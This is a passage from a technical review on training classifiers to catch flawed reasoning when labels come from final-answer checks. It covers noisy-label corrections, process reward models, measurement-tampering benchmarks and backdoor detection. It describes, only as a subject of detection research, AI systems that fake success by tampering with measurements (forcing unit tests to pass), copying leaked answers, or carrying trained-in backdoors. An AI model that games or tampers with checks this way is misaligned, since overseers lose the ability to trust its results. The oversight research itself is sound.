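The corrected loss also assumes that all flaws have the same noise rate. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) contrasts this with instance-dependent noise, where the rates vary with the example. A blurry X-ray, for instance, is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a clear one. For reasoning, the earlier split into slips and shortcuts has the same effect. With 20 sound solutions among the wrong answers, the split becomes:

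| Kind of solution | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Share with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 450 | 0.04 |
| Slips | 340 | 20 | 0.94 |
| Shortcuts | 40 | 130 | 0.24 |

The noise rate is about 6% for slips and 76% for shortcuts. As with the SCAR weights, correcting the loss with the overall rate of 28% gives the right total number of flaws but counts too many slips and too few shortcuts. The expected loss on a shortcut is 0.29m + 0.71a, so training treats shortcuts as mostly sound.

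*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the same correction with separate noise rates for each input. For shortcuts, the loss would be 4.97m − 3.97a for wrong answers and 1.22a − 0.22m for correct ones. Like propensity weighting, this correction removes the bias only if the developer knows the rate for each kind of flaw.

Even knowing the noise rates doesn't help if the classifier sees the final answer and can tell whether it's right. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* requires the two rates to sum to less than one for every input. But an outcome check always gives the same text the same label. A solution that passes is labeled "good" whether its reasoning is flawed or sound, so the noise rate for that text is 1 if the reasoning is flawed and 0 if it's sound. The two rates sum to exactly one, so J is zero.

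Other noisy-label methods make no explicit correction, and some don't require the noise rates. The calculations below assume a classifier that distinguishes the three kinds of solution and gives each kind a flaw score equal to its share of wrong answers.

### Robust losses

A robust loss limits how much a single wrong label can affect training. The procedure is simple:

1. Replace the usual logarithmic loss with one for which m + a is constant. An example is absolute error, where m = 1 − p and a = p if the classifier gives a flaw probability of p.
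2. Train on the noisy labels as usual.
3. If the noise rates differ between the classes, give the two labels different weights.

Suppose a classifier is 99% sure that a solution is flawed, but the label says "good". The logarithmic loss is 4.6, which pushes the classifier hard toward the wrong label, while the absolute error is only 0.99. Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two. It equals (1 − p^q) / q, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label. With q = 0.7, the loss is about 1.37.

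*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives the symmetry condition behind this approach. If both classes have a noise rate of ρ and m + a = 1, the expected loss on a flawed output is

(1 − ρ)m + ρ(1 − m) = (1 − 2ρ)m + ρ.

As long as ρ is below 0.5, the loss is lowest when m is lowest, so the noise doesn't change which classifier is best. But for shortcuts, ρ is 0.76 and the factor 1 − 2ρ is −0.53. The loss then falls as m rises, so training rewards the classifier for missing shortcuts. Reweighting the labels by the overall noise rates doesn't fix this, because the optimal cutoff is then 0.38 and shortcuts score only 0.24.

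### Keeping examples with a small loss

Neural networks tend to learn the general patterns in the data before they memorize individual wrong labels. Early in training, a mislabeled example therefore often has a large loss. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this to filter the data:

1. Train two networks from different random starting points.
2. For each batch, have each network select the examples on which its own loss is smallest.
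3. Update each network on the examples that the other one selected, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes.
4. Keep nearly all the examples at first, then reduce the share until the discarded part matches the estimated noise level.

In the example, 170 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so the developer would keep the 830 solutions with the smallest losses.

| Kind of solution | Answer | Count | Loss | Kept |
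|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 450 | 0.04 | 450 |
| Slips | Wrong | 340 | 0.06 | 340 |
| Shortcuts | Correct | 130 | 0.27 | 40 |
| Shortcuts | Wrong | 40 | 1.45 | 0 |
| Slips | Correct | 20 | 2.89 | 0 |
| Sound | Wrong | 20 | 3.16 | 0 |

The selection works well for slips and sound solutions, since it removes all 40 that are mislabeled. But it also removes the 40 shortcuts with wrong answers, which were the only evidence that shortcuts are bad. The 40 shortcuts it keeps are all labeled "good", so further training teaches the classifier to approve shortcuts. If the classifier can't yet tell shortcuts from sound solutions, the selection keeps more shortcuts, about 110.

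Small losses are a poor guide to which labels are correct here, because shortcuts follow regular patterns. A network can learn "guesses with confident wording are good" as a general rule, just as it learns "contradictions are bad", without memorizing each mislabeled case.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

*Confident Learning* (2019) uses predicted probabilities to find the wrong labels:

1. Divide the data into parts, and score each part with a classifier trained on the others. This prevents the classifier from simply memorizing the labels it has to judge.
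2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the classifier gives to that label among the examples that carry it. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
3. Count an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, choose the class with the higher probability.
4. Compare these assignments with the given labels, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The result estimates how often each kind of mislabeling occurs.
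5. Remove the examples most likely to have wrong labels, and train again.

In the example, the threshold is 0.83 for "flawed" and 0.89 for "sound". Slips have a flaw probability of 0.94, so the method finds the 20 slips with correct answers. It also finds the 20 sound solutions with wrong answers. Shortcuts have probabilities of 0.24 for "flawed" and 0.76 for "sound", so they reach neither threshold and the method doesn't count them. It would estimate that 20 / 470 ≈ 4% of the correct answers are flawed, but the true figure is 25%.

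Scoring held-out data doesn't help, because the link between shortcuts and correct answers is just as strong there. If the classifier can solve the problems itself, its predictions match nearly all the labels, and the method finds almost nothing to correct.

### Results from language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how random label errors affect three older language models trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 20% of the training labels reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. Flipping 40% reduced it from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2 7B. Random flips are probably an easy case. In earlier work that the paper cites, the language model BERT did well with random noise but much worse with realistic noise that depended on the input.

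Zhu and Kang tested a noise correction on errors that depended on the question. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR after replacing half the reference answers with wrong answers produced by the same model. Even with the true noise rates, the correction gave no consistent improvement over ordinary training. All five modified training methods they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below ordinary training on clean data.

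When all the reference answers were wrong, the model's average reward was 149% higher than when they were correct, because the model was already inclined to give those wrong answers. This is some of the most relevant evidence that systematic errors can be easier to fit than the truth, but it comes from a model learning to solve problems, not a classifier learning to judge reasoning.

Corrections can work when the errors follow a simple pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in outcome checks, describes an experiment in which a checker rejected right answers because of their format. A correction that needed only the rate of these wrong rejections raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. Developers can estimate that rate by sending about 10% of the rejections to a small language model for a second check. The same second check could find many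 of the 20 sound solutions in the running example.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, correct wrong reference answers during training. They found that early in RLVR, a model improves on problems with wrong reference answers almost as fast as on the others. Their method therefore replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has been the most common throughout training and its share is rising. With half the reference answers replaced by strings the model was unlikely to produce, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. For an oversight classifier, the method could recover sound solutions that were labeled wrong because of a wrong reference answer. It would not help detect the 150 flawed solutions with correct answers, because their answers already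 match the reference.

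## Inferring the correctness of each step from the final answer

A label on a whole solution does not show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, so it could flag the bad expansion 2x − 3 = 10 even though the solution ends in the correct answer, x = 8. At each step, the model reads the problem and everything written so far, then outputs rₜ, its estimated probability that step t is sound. A textbook, Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual training loss:

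−Σ [yₜ ln rₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − rₜ)],

where yₜ is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a flawed one.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the data set used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its annotators judged each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. Such labeling is slow and expensive, so many developers infer the labels from final answers instead.

### Counting successful continuations

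The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation:

1. Cut off the solution after step t.
2. Have a model finish it several times, often eight.
3. Check the final answers.
4. Use the share of correct answers as a soft label. Alternatively, give the step a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.
5. Repeat for each step, and discard everything after the first step with a label of 0.

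Suppose a developer cuts off the earlier solution after "Expanding the bracket gives 2x − 3 = 10" and samples eight continuations. Four work correctly from the wrong equation and get x = 6.5. Two explicitly correct the mistake, one returns to the original equation without comment, and one makes the second error that cancels the first. These last four all end in x = 8, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.5 and a hard label of 1.

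The opposite can happen on a hard competition problem. Suppose the first step is a correct and useful substitution, but the model solves the problem from there only 5% of the time. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%, so the correct step will probably get a hard label of 0.

If each of the eight continuations succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A wrong step from which the model still reaches the correct answer 20% of the time is therefore labeled correct 83% of the time.

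In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels on PRM800K. They used seven models to write the continuations, and the hard labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

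Zhang and colleagues, the Alibaba team that hand-checked correct solutions for flawed steps, found that performance fell as they raised the threshold for labeling a step correct above one success in eight. Yet *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with very few successes often succeed by accident, for example through later self-correction, and act like wrong steps mislabeled as correct. Both results make sense if low-scoring steps include both wrong steps and correct but difficult ones, because a higher threshold mislabels the difficult ones as wrong.

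### Valid steps and promising steps

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is promising if a model that continues from it is likely to reach the right answer. Promise, unlike validity, depends on which model finishes the solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained on Monte Carlo labels is a value model, which predicts future success. Some researchers want a value model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that its final answer will be correct, which is reasonable when the goal is to find right answers.

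For an oversight classifier, the difference matters most when a shortcut works reliably. In the triangle problem whose prompt mentions that the answer is 30 cm, a first step that copies the 30 might lead to the correct answer in all eight continuations, while an honest first step does so in seven. A model trained on hard labels learns to approve both steps. One trained on soft labels learns to score the copying step 1.0 and the honest step 0.875, because the training loss is lowest when the score equals the average label.

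The earlier split of 550 flawed solutions into slips and shortcuts shows the same problem. Shortcuts reached the right answer in 130 of 170 cases, and slips in 20 of 380. If continuations succeed at the same rates, at least one of eight will succeed for practically every shortcut, but for only about 35% of slips. The hard labels would therefore mark most slips as incorrect, but almost no shortcuts.

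Monte Carlo labels can detect a bad step when the model reached the correct answer by luck that is unlikely to repeat. In the earlier example of a miracle step, the model worked out x = −827 and then wrote the correct answer, 73. New continuations from −827 would rarely arrive at 73, so the label would probably be 0, correctly. But if a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, nearly every continuation succeeds, so the step is labeled correct even though the method is invalid.

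Zhang and colleagues tested for this weakness on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. In 521 of them, the answer was correct but a step was wrong. The table shows how often each process reward model located the error. The counts come from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for the four problem sources.

| Training labels | Model size | Errors located | Share |
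|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd, a public data set) | 7B | 19 of 521 | 4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 7B | 174 of 521 | 33% |
| Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 7B | 290 of 521 | 56% |
| Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 72B | 342 of 521 | 66% |

The three smaller models started from the same base model, but their training sets also differed in size and content, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

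A developer who evaluates these models by final answers could easily miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared two process reward models, one trained on their own 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and one trained on human labels. When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the Monte Carlo model chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time and the human-label model 64.9%. But at finding errors on ProcessBench, the Monte Carlo model scored 40.1 and the human-label model 56.5. In four publicly available models, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the last step, which usually contains the answer, so these models had apparently drifted toward judging answers.

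### Keeping labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is consensus filtering. They have a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check each solution step by step, and they keep the solution only if this model and the Monte Carlo labels agree on where the first error is or that there is none.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on the full set with Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. The final version was trained on the 1.5 million solutions that survived from an initial 3 million, and scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters. Scores here are ProcessBench's version of F1, which is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of flawed solutions whose first error the model locates, and the share of sound solutions it passes.

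The method assumes that the judge and the Monte Carlo labels rarely make the same mistake. For flawed solutions with correct answers, it mostly removes bad examples rather than relabeling them. Suppose the Monte Carlo labels mark no errors in the 600 outputs with correct answers, and the judge flags 90 of the 150 flawed ones and 45 of the 450 sound ones. Filtering discards those 135 and keeps 60 flawed and 405 sound outputs, so contamination falls from 25% to 13%. The classifier still gets no labeled examples of flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. It has to learn to recognize such flaws from similar ones in solutions with wrong answers, and the 56% in the table suggests that it often can.

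### Copying the answer's label to every step

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, skip the continuations. Every step gets a label of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This amounts to Monte Carlo estimation with one continuation, the original one. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the model divides its probability three ways, between "right", "wrong" and a buffer for doubtful steps. Training works as follows:

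1. For each step, switch the buffer on with a probability equal to the buffer's own share, and off otherwise.
2. If the label is 1, the loss is −ln(right + buffer) with the switch on and −ln(right) with it off. If the label is 0, "wrong" replaces "right".
3. For the last step, leave out the buffer and give the loss extra weight.

The random switch stops the model from putting everything in the buffer, which would otherwise satisfy every label.

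Suppose the model gives a flawed step behind a correct answer probabilities of 0.1 for "right", 0.3 for "wrong" and 0.6 for the buffer. Ordinary training has a loss of 2.30. With the buffer, the loss is 0.36 when the switch is on and 2.30 when it is off, or about 1.14 on average. Training with the buffer still pushes the model to approve the flawed step, but less strongly.

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels. It scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 when trained with the Monte Carlo labels and 56.5 with human labels. In a test with 20% of the data, the score was 28.5 without the random switch or the extra weight on the last step, 34.3 with the switch alone and 49.1 with both. Most of the gain came from adding the extra weight on the last step, which is the one most closely tied to the answer.

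The buffer relies on the model being uncertain about steps with wrong labels. This is plausible for a correct first step in a failed solution, since similar steps also appear in successful ones. But a shortcut that usually leads to the right answer has consistent labels, so the model is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses only final answers, but assumes that a solution is correct if and only if every step is. The steps with the highest estimated chance of error therefore dominate the prediction for the whole solution. This suits wrong answers, because it lets the model attribute the error to particular steps. But when a flawed solution reaches a correct answer, training lowers the bad step's estimated chance of error, which is the opposite of what an oversight classifier needs. If the model correctly gives the bad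 step a 90% chance of being wrong, it also gives the whole solution a close to 90% chance of being wrong, and the "correct" label pushes both estimates down.

Jia and colleagues first tried using only the highest step score. The model soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step and gave all earlier steps a trivial value. They avoided this by giving every step some weight.

### Relying on questions the model can solve

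Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where Monte Carlo labels go wrong in *SCAN*. When a model rarely solved a question, it tended to place the first error too early, because it could not reach the right answer even from correct steps. Strong models tended to place the first error too late on questions they usually solved, because they could correct the first mistake or two. A label of "no errors" was more reliable on questions the model usually solved.

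Their method uses the model's success rate on each question, which they call self-confidence:

1. Sample 64 or 128 solutions per question, and calculate the share with correct answers.
2. On questions with high self-confidence, accept solutions with correct answers as sound without checking their steps.
3. For wrong answers to those questions, run eight continuations from each step to find the first step from which none succeeds.
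4. Give the two steps before that point soft labels, since the true error may be there. The label is the share of successful continuations divided by self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. With 20% success and 80% self-confidence, it is 0.25.
5. Give earlier steps hard labels.

The 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on 101,000 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as when trained on human labels. Adding data from two other models raised the score to 59.1. Before training, the same model scored 19.9 when prompted to judge the solutions.

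SCAN therefore corrects misplaced error labels in wrong answers. It handles correct answers only by avoiding hard questions, where flawed reasoning is more common. This fails when a model succeeds through a shortcut. For example, if a leaked hint lets the model answer a question every time, its self-confidence is 100% and all the copied solutions enter the training set labeled as sound.

### Discounting successful repairs

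Xie and colleagues account for self-correction by having a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, review each continuation that reaches the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrects step t, the continuation counts as a failure for step t. With continuations from the same 7-billion-parameter model, this check raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 68%.

They then clean up the remaining labels by training the process reward model repeatedly. Whenever the model's score differs from a label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then retrain the model. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. On 128,000 solutions, the ProcessBench score was 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training.

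One solution factors 10,101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The model trained on ordinary labels scored this step 89 out of 100, and the final model, after both stages, scored it 36. In another example, the score for correctly converting 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 rose from 40 to 89.

The first stage can correct a wrong step's label when continuations still reach the right answer, but only if they repair the error explicitly. In the bracket example, the judge would reject the two continuations that fixed the expansion. The continuation that silently returned to the original equation and the one with canceling errors would still count as successes, so the hard label would stay at 1. Silent recovery may be common, since Jia and Mu found that Gemma usually ignored planted errors in grade-school problems without comment. The second stage assumes that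 a label is usually wrong when the model strongly disagrees with it, so it will not catch labels that approve shortcuts if the model has learned to approve them too.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the model. For each step, it predicts the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs flawed reasoning. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

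vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − break) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × repair.

Suppose the bad expansion has a break probability of 0.9, so v falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next step corrects it, with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, v rises to about 0.91. The model can then give a high probability to the final answer being correct while still giving the expansion a high break probability. But if the next step is a second error that cancels the first, nothing has really been repaired, and training on the "correct" label pushes the model to treat either the expansion as harmless or the second error as a repair.

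Gan and colleagues limit this risk by training on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and by using final-answer labels that a judge has filtered. Their model outperformed Zhang and colleagues' by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions, but that test does not measure how well the model finds flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

### Learning without checking answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither step labels nor final-answer checks. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step j adds the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and the log-probability of a minus after step j.

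For example, suppose the probabilities of a plus after each of three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It is 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error.

The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier verdicts serve as examples for later ones. A process reward model is then trained by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with high joint scores. This objective alone favored giving every solution the same verdict, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty when the model marked too many solutions as having an error at the first step or no error.

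Training with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the PRM800K solutions, without their labels, raised the average ProcessBench score to about 48, from about 37 when the same model judged each solution separately. The training doesn't treat a correct answer as evidence of sound steps, so it avoids the contamination that affects the other methods. It does assume, however, that the language model's own judgments are mostly right. If the model accepts an unjustified generalization, training will reinforce that judgment.

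### False alarms on sound solutions

A single ProcessBench score can hide a large number of false alarms. The table shows the two rates that make up the score for Omni-MATH, the hardest source of problems. The last model has 14 billion parameters, and the others have about 7 billion.

| Training labels | Flawed solutions with first error located | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 12% | 54% |
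| Human (PRM800K) | 30% | 86% |
| Consensus filtering (Zhang and colleagues) | 55% | 83% |
| FreePRM (Sun and colleagues) | 28% | 73% |
| SCAN (Ding, Shi and colleagues) | 38% | 53% |
| Repair discounting and repeated training (Xie and colleagues) | 33% | 62% |
| No labels (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 34% | 48% |

SCAN scores higher overall than human labels, but it flags 47% of the sound solutions here. At that rate, it would raise about 210 false alarms on the 450 sound outputs in the running example, which has only 150 flawed outputs. Consensus filtering would raise about 77 false alarms.

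The flawed solutions in this table include those with wrong answers, so a method can improve its score without getting better at finding flaws behind correct answers. On solutions with correct answers only, consensus filtering located more errors than Monte Carlo or human labels did, but it depends on a judge ten times the size of the smaller model it trains.

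## Learning from a small trusted set and the model's internal representations

Most of the methods so far get their labels from an outcome check, which misjudges some outputs. A developer can usually be more certain about very easy cases. If a model solves x + 3 = 5 in one line and writes x = 2, a hidden flaw is unlikely. Cases like this can form a trusted set, a small set of examples whose true labels the developer knows. A classifier can learn from the trusted set and then judge harder outputs, if what it learned still applies to them.

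*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies another form of this problem. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good, for example by forcing unit tests to pass instead of fixing the program. The developer has a trusted set, where every measurement matches the truth, and a larger, harder untrusted set, where the developer sees the measurements but not the truth. The untrusted cases with only good measurements are therefore a mixture of real and fake successes, like the 600 correct outputs in the running example, of which 450 are sound and 150 are flawed.

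The main metric is the AUROC for ranking real successes above fake ones. It covers only cases with good measurements, so a classifier that merely predicts the measurements gets about 0.5.

Roger and colleagues give two reasons for including no fake successes in the trusted set. First, labeling a fake requires a further check, such as human judgment, and they want methods that still work when a model can fool that check too. Second, people may find it too hard to construct a convincing fake in a situation they understand well enough to know the truth. Fakes are often easier to identify in mathematics, because trained readers can find many of the flaws behind correct answers.

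### A diamond in a vault

In the simplest of the four data sets, each example is a short Python program about a vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" change the list or other parts of the program. The ground truth is whether the diamond is still in the vault at the end. Three measurements check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

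| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Name | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the vault | Good | Good | Good | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | Bad | Bad | Bad | No |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Good | Good | Good | Yes |
| The protector adds a hard rock and overwrites the other two checks, and the robber takes the diamond | Good | Good | Good | No |

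The last program is a fake success. Trusted programs use only 29 simple action templates, none of which can produce a fake success. Untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, half of them successes, and 20,000 untrusted programs. The untrusted programs consist of 8,000 real successes, 2,000 fake successes, 7,000 programs with three bad measurements, and 3,000 with mixed measurements.

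The other data sets have the same structure. The table's last column gives the share of fakes among untrusted training cases whose measurements are all good. This share corresponds to the contamination rate.

| Data set | Truth to detect | Measurements | Trusted cases | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, name | Programs with simple actions | 20% |
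| Generated stories | A fictional AI really makes its profit target | An auditor visits the bank's website, phones the bank and analyzes transactions | Stories in simple language | 45% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten text, which other conditions can also cause | Texts with a limited set of conditions | 9% |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | Functions of at most four lines | 11% |

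### Using the trusted set

Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict each measurement and whether all of them would be good. Accurate predictions may require determining whether the diamond is there, so the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) may contain that information. A linear probe is a learned weighted sum of the activations, meant to extract this information.

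The techniques differ mainly in which cases they contrast.

| Technique | Treated as good | Treated as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all measurements | Every case with only good measurements | Every other case |
| Fine-tuning on the trusted set | Trusted successes | Trusted failures |
| Inconsistency probe | The whole trusted set | Untrusted cases with mixed measurements |
| Dirtiness probe | Trusted successes | Untrusted cases with only good measurements |
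| Concept erasure | Trusted successes | Trusted failures |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trusted successes | Every case with a bad measurement |

The first two methods are simple baselines. Fine-tuning on all measurements has the same flaw as treating every correct answer as good. Fine-tuning on the trusted set avoids contaminated labels, but a classifier can fit that set equally well by detecting the diamond or by predicting the measurements.

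The inconsistency probe relies on examples of failed tampering. If the protector had overwritten only the shine check, the shine would look good after the theft but the other two measurements would not. A probe trained on such cases may also recognize tampering that succeeded. This method requires several measurements. A mathematics problem with one final answer provides only one, so the developer would have to add another check, such as asking the question again without a suspected hint.

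The dirtiness probe is a form of PU learning, with trusted successes as the labeled class and the other apparent successes as the unlabeled mixture. But trusted successes are unusually easy cases, which violates SCAR. Suppose 4,000 of the 8,000 untrusted real successes look just like trusted ones, and the other 4,000 look as unfamiliar as the 2,000 fakes. The probe ranks the first group above the fakes but can't separate the second group from the fakes, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probe does better only if fakes look less familiar than real successes on hard cases.

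Concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that separates cases with only good measurements from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set. If z is a case's activations and n is that direction, scaled to length one, the method replaces z with

z − (z · n)n.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one for good measurements and one for the diamond. Real successes are at (1, 1), fakes at (1, 0) and failures at (0, 0). If 20% of the apparent successes are fake, their average is (1, 0.8), so erasure removes that direction. The remaining component is proportional to 0.8 times the first number minus the second, which is −0.2 for real successes, 0 for failures and 0.8 for fakes. A probe trained on trusted cases learns that lower is better, so it gives fakes the worst scores.

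With only 2% fakes, real successes would be at −0.02, and noise could easily hide the difference between them and failures. This may help explain why concept erasure beat the inconsistency and dirtiness probes on the diamond data only when fakes were common relative to real successes.

Exclusion fine-tuning leaves the ambiguous cases out when it trains the overall verdict, but still uses them to train predictions of the individual measurements. This is meant to make the verdict depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. In practice, training the measurement predictions seems unnecessary. On the diamond data, exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89, and training only the verdict on the same unambiguous cases gave 0.90. The equivalent for mathematics would be to discard the 600 correct outputs and train on the 400 wrong answers and a set of verified solutions.

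### Results on the four data sets

The techniques worked best on the diamond programs. The inconsistency probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. Both clearly beat the baselines, as did concept erasure and exclusion fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the four techniques compare with a probe trained on true labels. They describe all four as well behind that probe when discussing the diamond results, but their summary table shows them close to it.

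The diamond results also held for action templates absent from training, and changed little when the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters. The techniques therefore seem not to depend much on the model's prior knowledge of Python, but they may still exploit patterns that exist only because a program generated the data.

On the generated stories, the inconsistency probe was again the best, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure. None scored close to the probe trained on true labels, which was almost perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly, and probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked the fakes higher. The harder stories often include honest AIs that make their profit through hacking or forgery, which may explain these probes' low scores.

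The inconsistency and dirtiness probes also beat the baselines on text properties, but remained far from the ceiling. On function correctness, they did worse than the baselines, and no technique closed the large gap to a probe trained on true labels. Function correctness is probably the most relevant of the four data sets for flawed reasoning, because its fakes are wrong programs that happen to pass their tests. A program that passes some tests and fails others usually has an ordinary bug, so mixed results are poor evidence of tampering. The models were also bad at predicting the test results.

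A developer also needs a cutoff. On the diamond data, Roger and colleagues set one without any true labels by modeling the scores of all apparent successes as a mixture of two bell curves and treating the lower one as the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the actual rates were 3.8% for the inconsistency probe and 3.5% for the dirtiness probe. They expect choosing a cutoff to be harder on real data, where fakes may form several clusters.

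These early results come from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, none of which had learned to evade detection. The benchmarks attracted little follow-up work at first, and a reader who reviewed *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' own summary, found only two citations of the paper.

A newer approach compares mechanisms instead of activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted examples and on the suspect output. If the losses rise and fall together, the same internal mechanism probably produced both. The suspect output's score is the average correlation between its loss changes and those of the trusted examples, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

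The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that a particular trigger activates. This makes backdoors easier to detect than most flawed reasoning, since a model that makes two canceling algebra errors may be using the same mechanism as when it gets the algebra right. The method is more promising for detecting when a model copies a leaked answer, because copying is more likely to use a different mechanism from solving the problem.

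### Sorting a mixture by its activations

Other methods look for structure in the activations of unlabeled outputs. *HaloScope* does this for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. It treats the unlabeled outputs as a mixture in which a share π is hallucinated and the rest is truthful. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activations f at the last token of each output, and subtract the average over all outputs.
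2. Find the k directions v₁, …, vₖ along which the outputs vary most, using singular value decomposition. Each direction has a weight σⱼ that reflects how much they vary along it.
3. Score each output by ζ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ(f · vⱼ)².
4. Treat outputs above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
5. Train a small neural network to separate the two groups.

The score assumes that hallucinations are a minority and lie far from the average. Suppose each class forms a tight cluster, the clusters are a distance D apart, and a fraction π of the outputs are hallucinated. If the score uses one direction, it is proportional to (1 − π)²D² for hallucinated outputs and π²D² for truthful ones. At π = 0.25, hallucinations score nine times as high. At π = 0.5 the scores are equal, and above that the method swaps the two labels. The same could happen when the method is used to detect flawed reasoning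 on hard problems, since people rejected 53% of the OlympiadBench solutions with correct answers that Mang and colleagues collected.

HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2 7B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The same kind of classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810. HaloScope still used some labels, from 100 validation questions, to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold.

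Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, argue that a model's ordinary activations often don't separate truthful and hallucinated outputs well. They therefore change the activations, using 32 labeled examples for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other data set:

1. Add a trainable vector v to the activations h at a middle layer, giving h + λv, where λ sets the strength. The rest of the model stays the same.
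2. Train v so that truthful and hallucinated examples form two separate clusters at the last layer. The probability of each class depends on how closely an output's direction matches the center of that cluster.
3. Assign provisional labels to the unlabeled outputs, forcing the overall share of hallucinations to match the share in the labeled examples.
4. Add the 128 outputs with the most confident labels to the training set, and train again.

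The table gives AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the steering vector's performance when all the training outputs have true labels.

| Questions | HaloScope | Vector, labeled examples only | Vector, with unlabeled outputs | Vector, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
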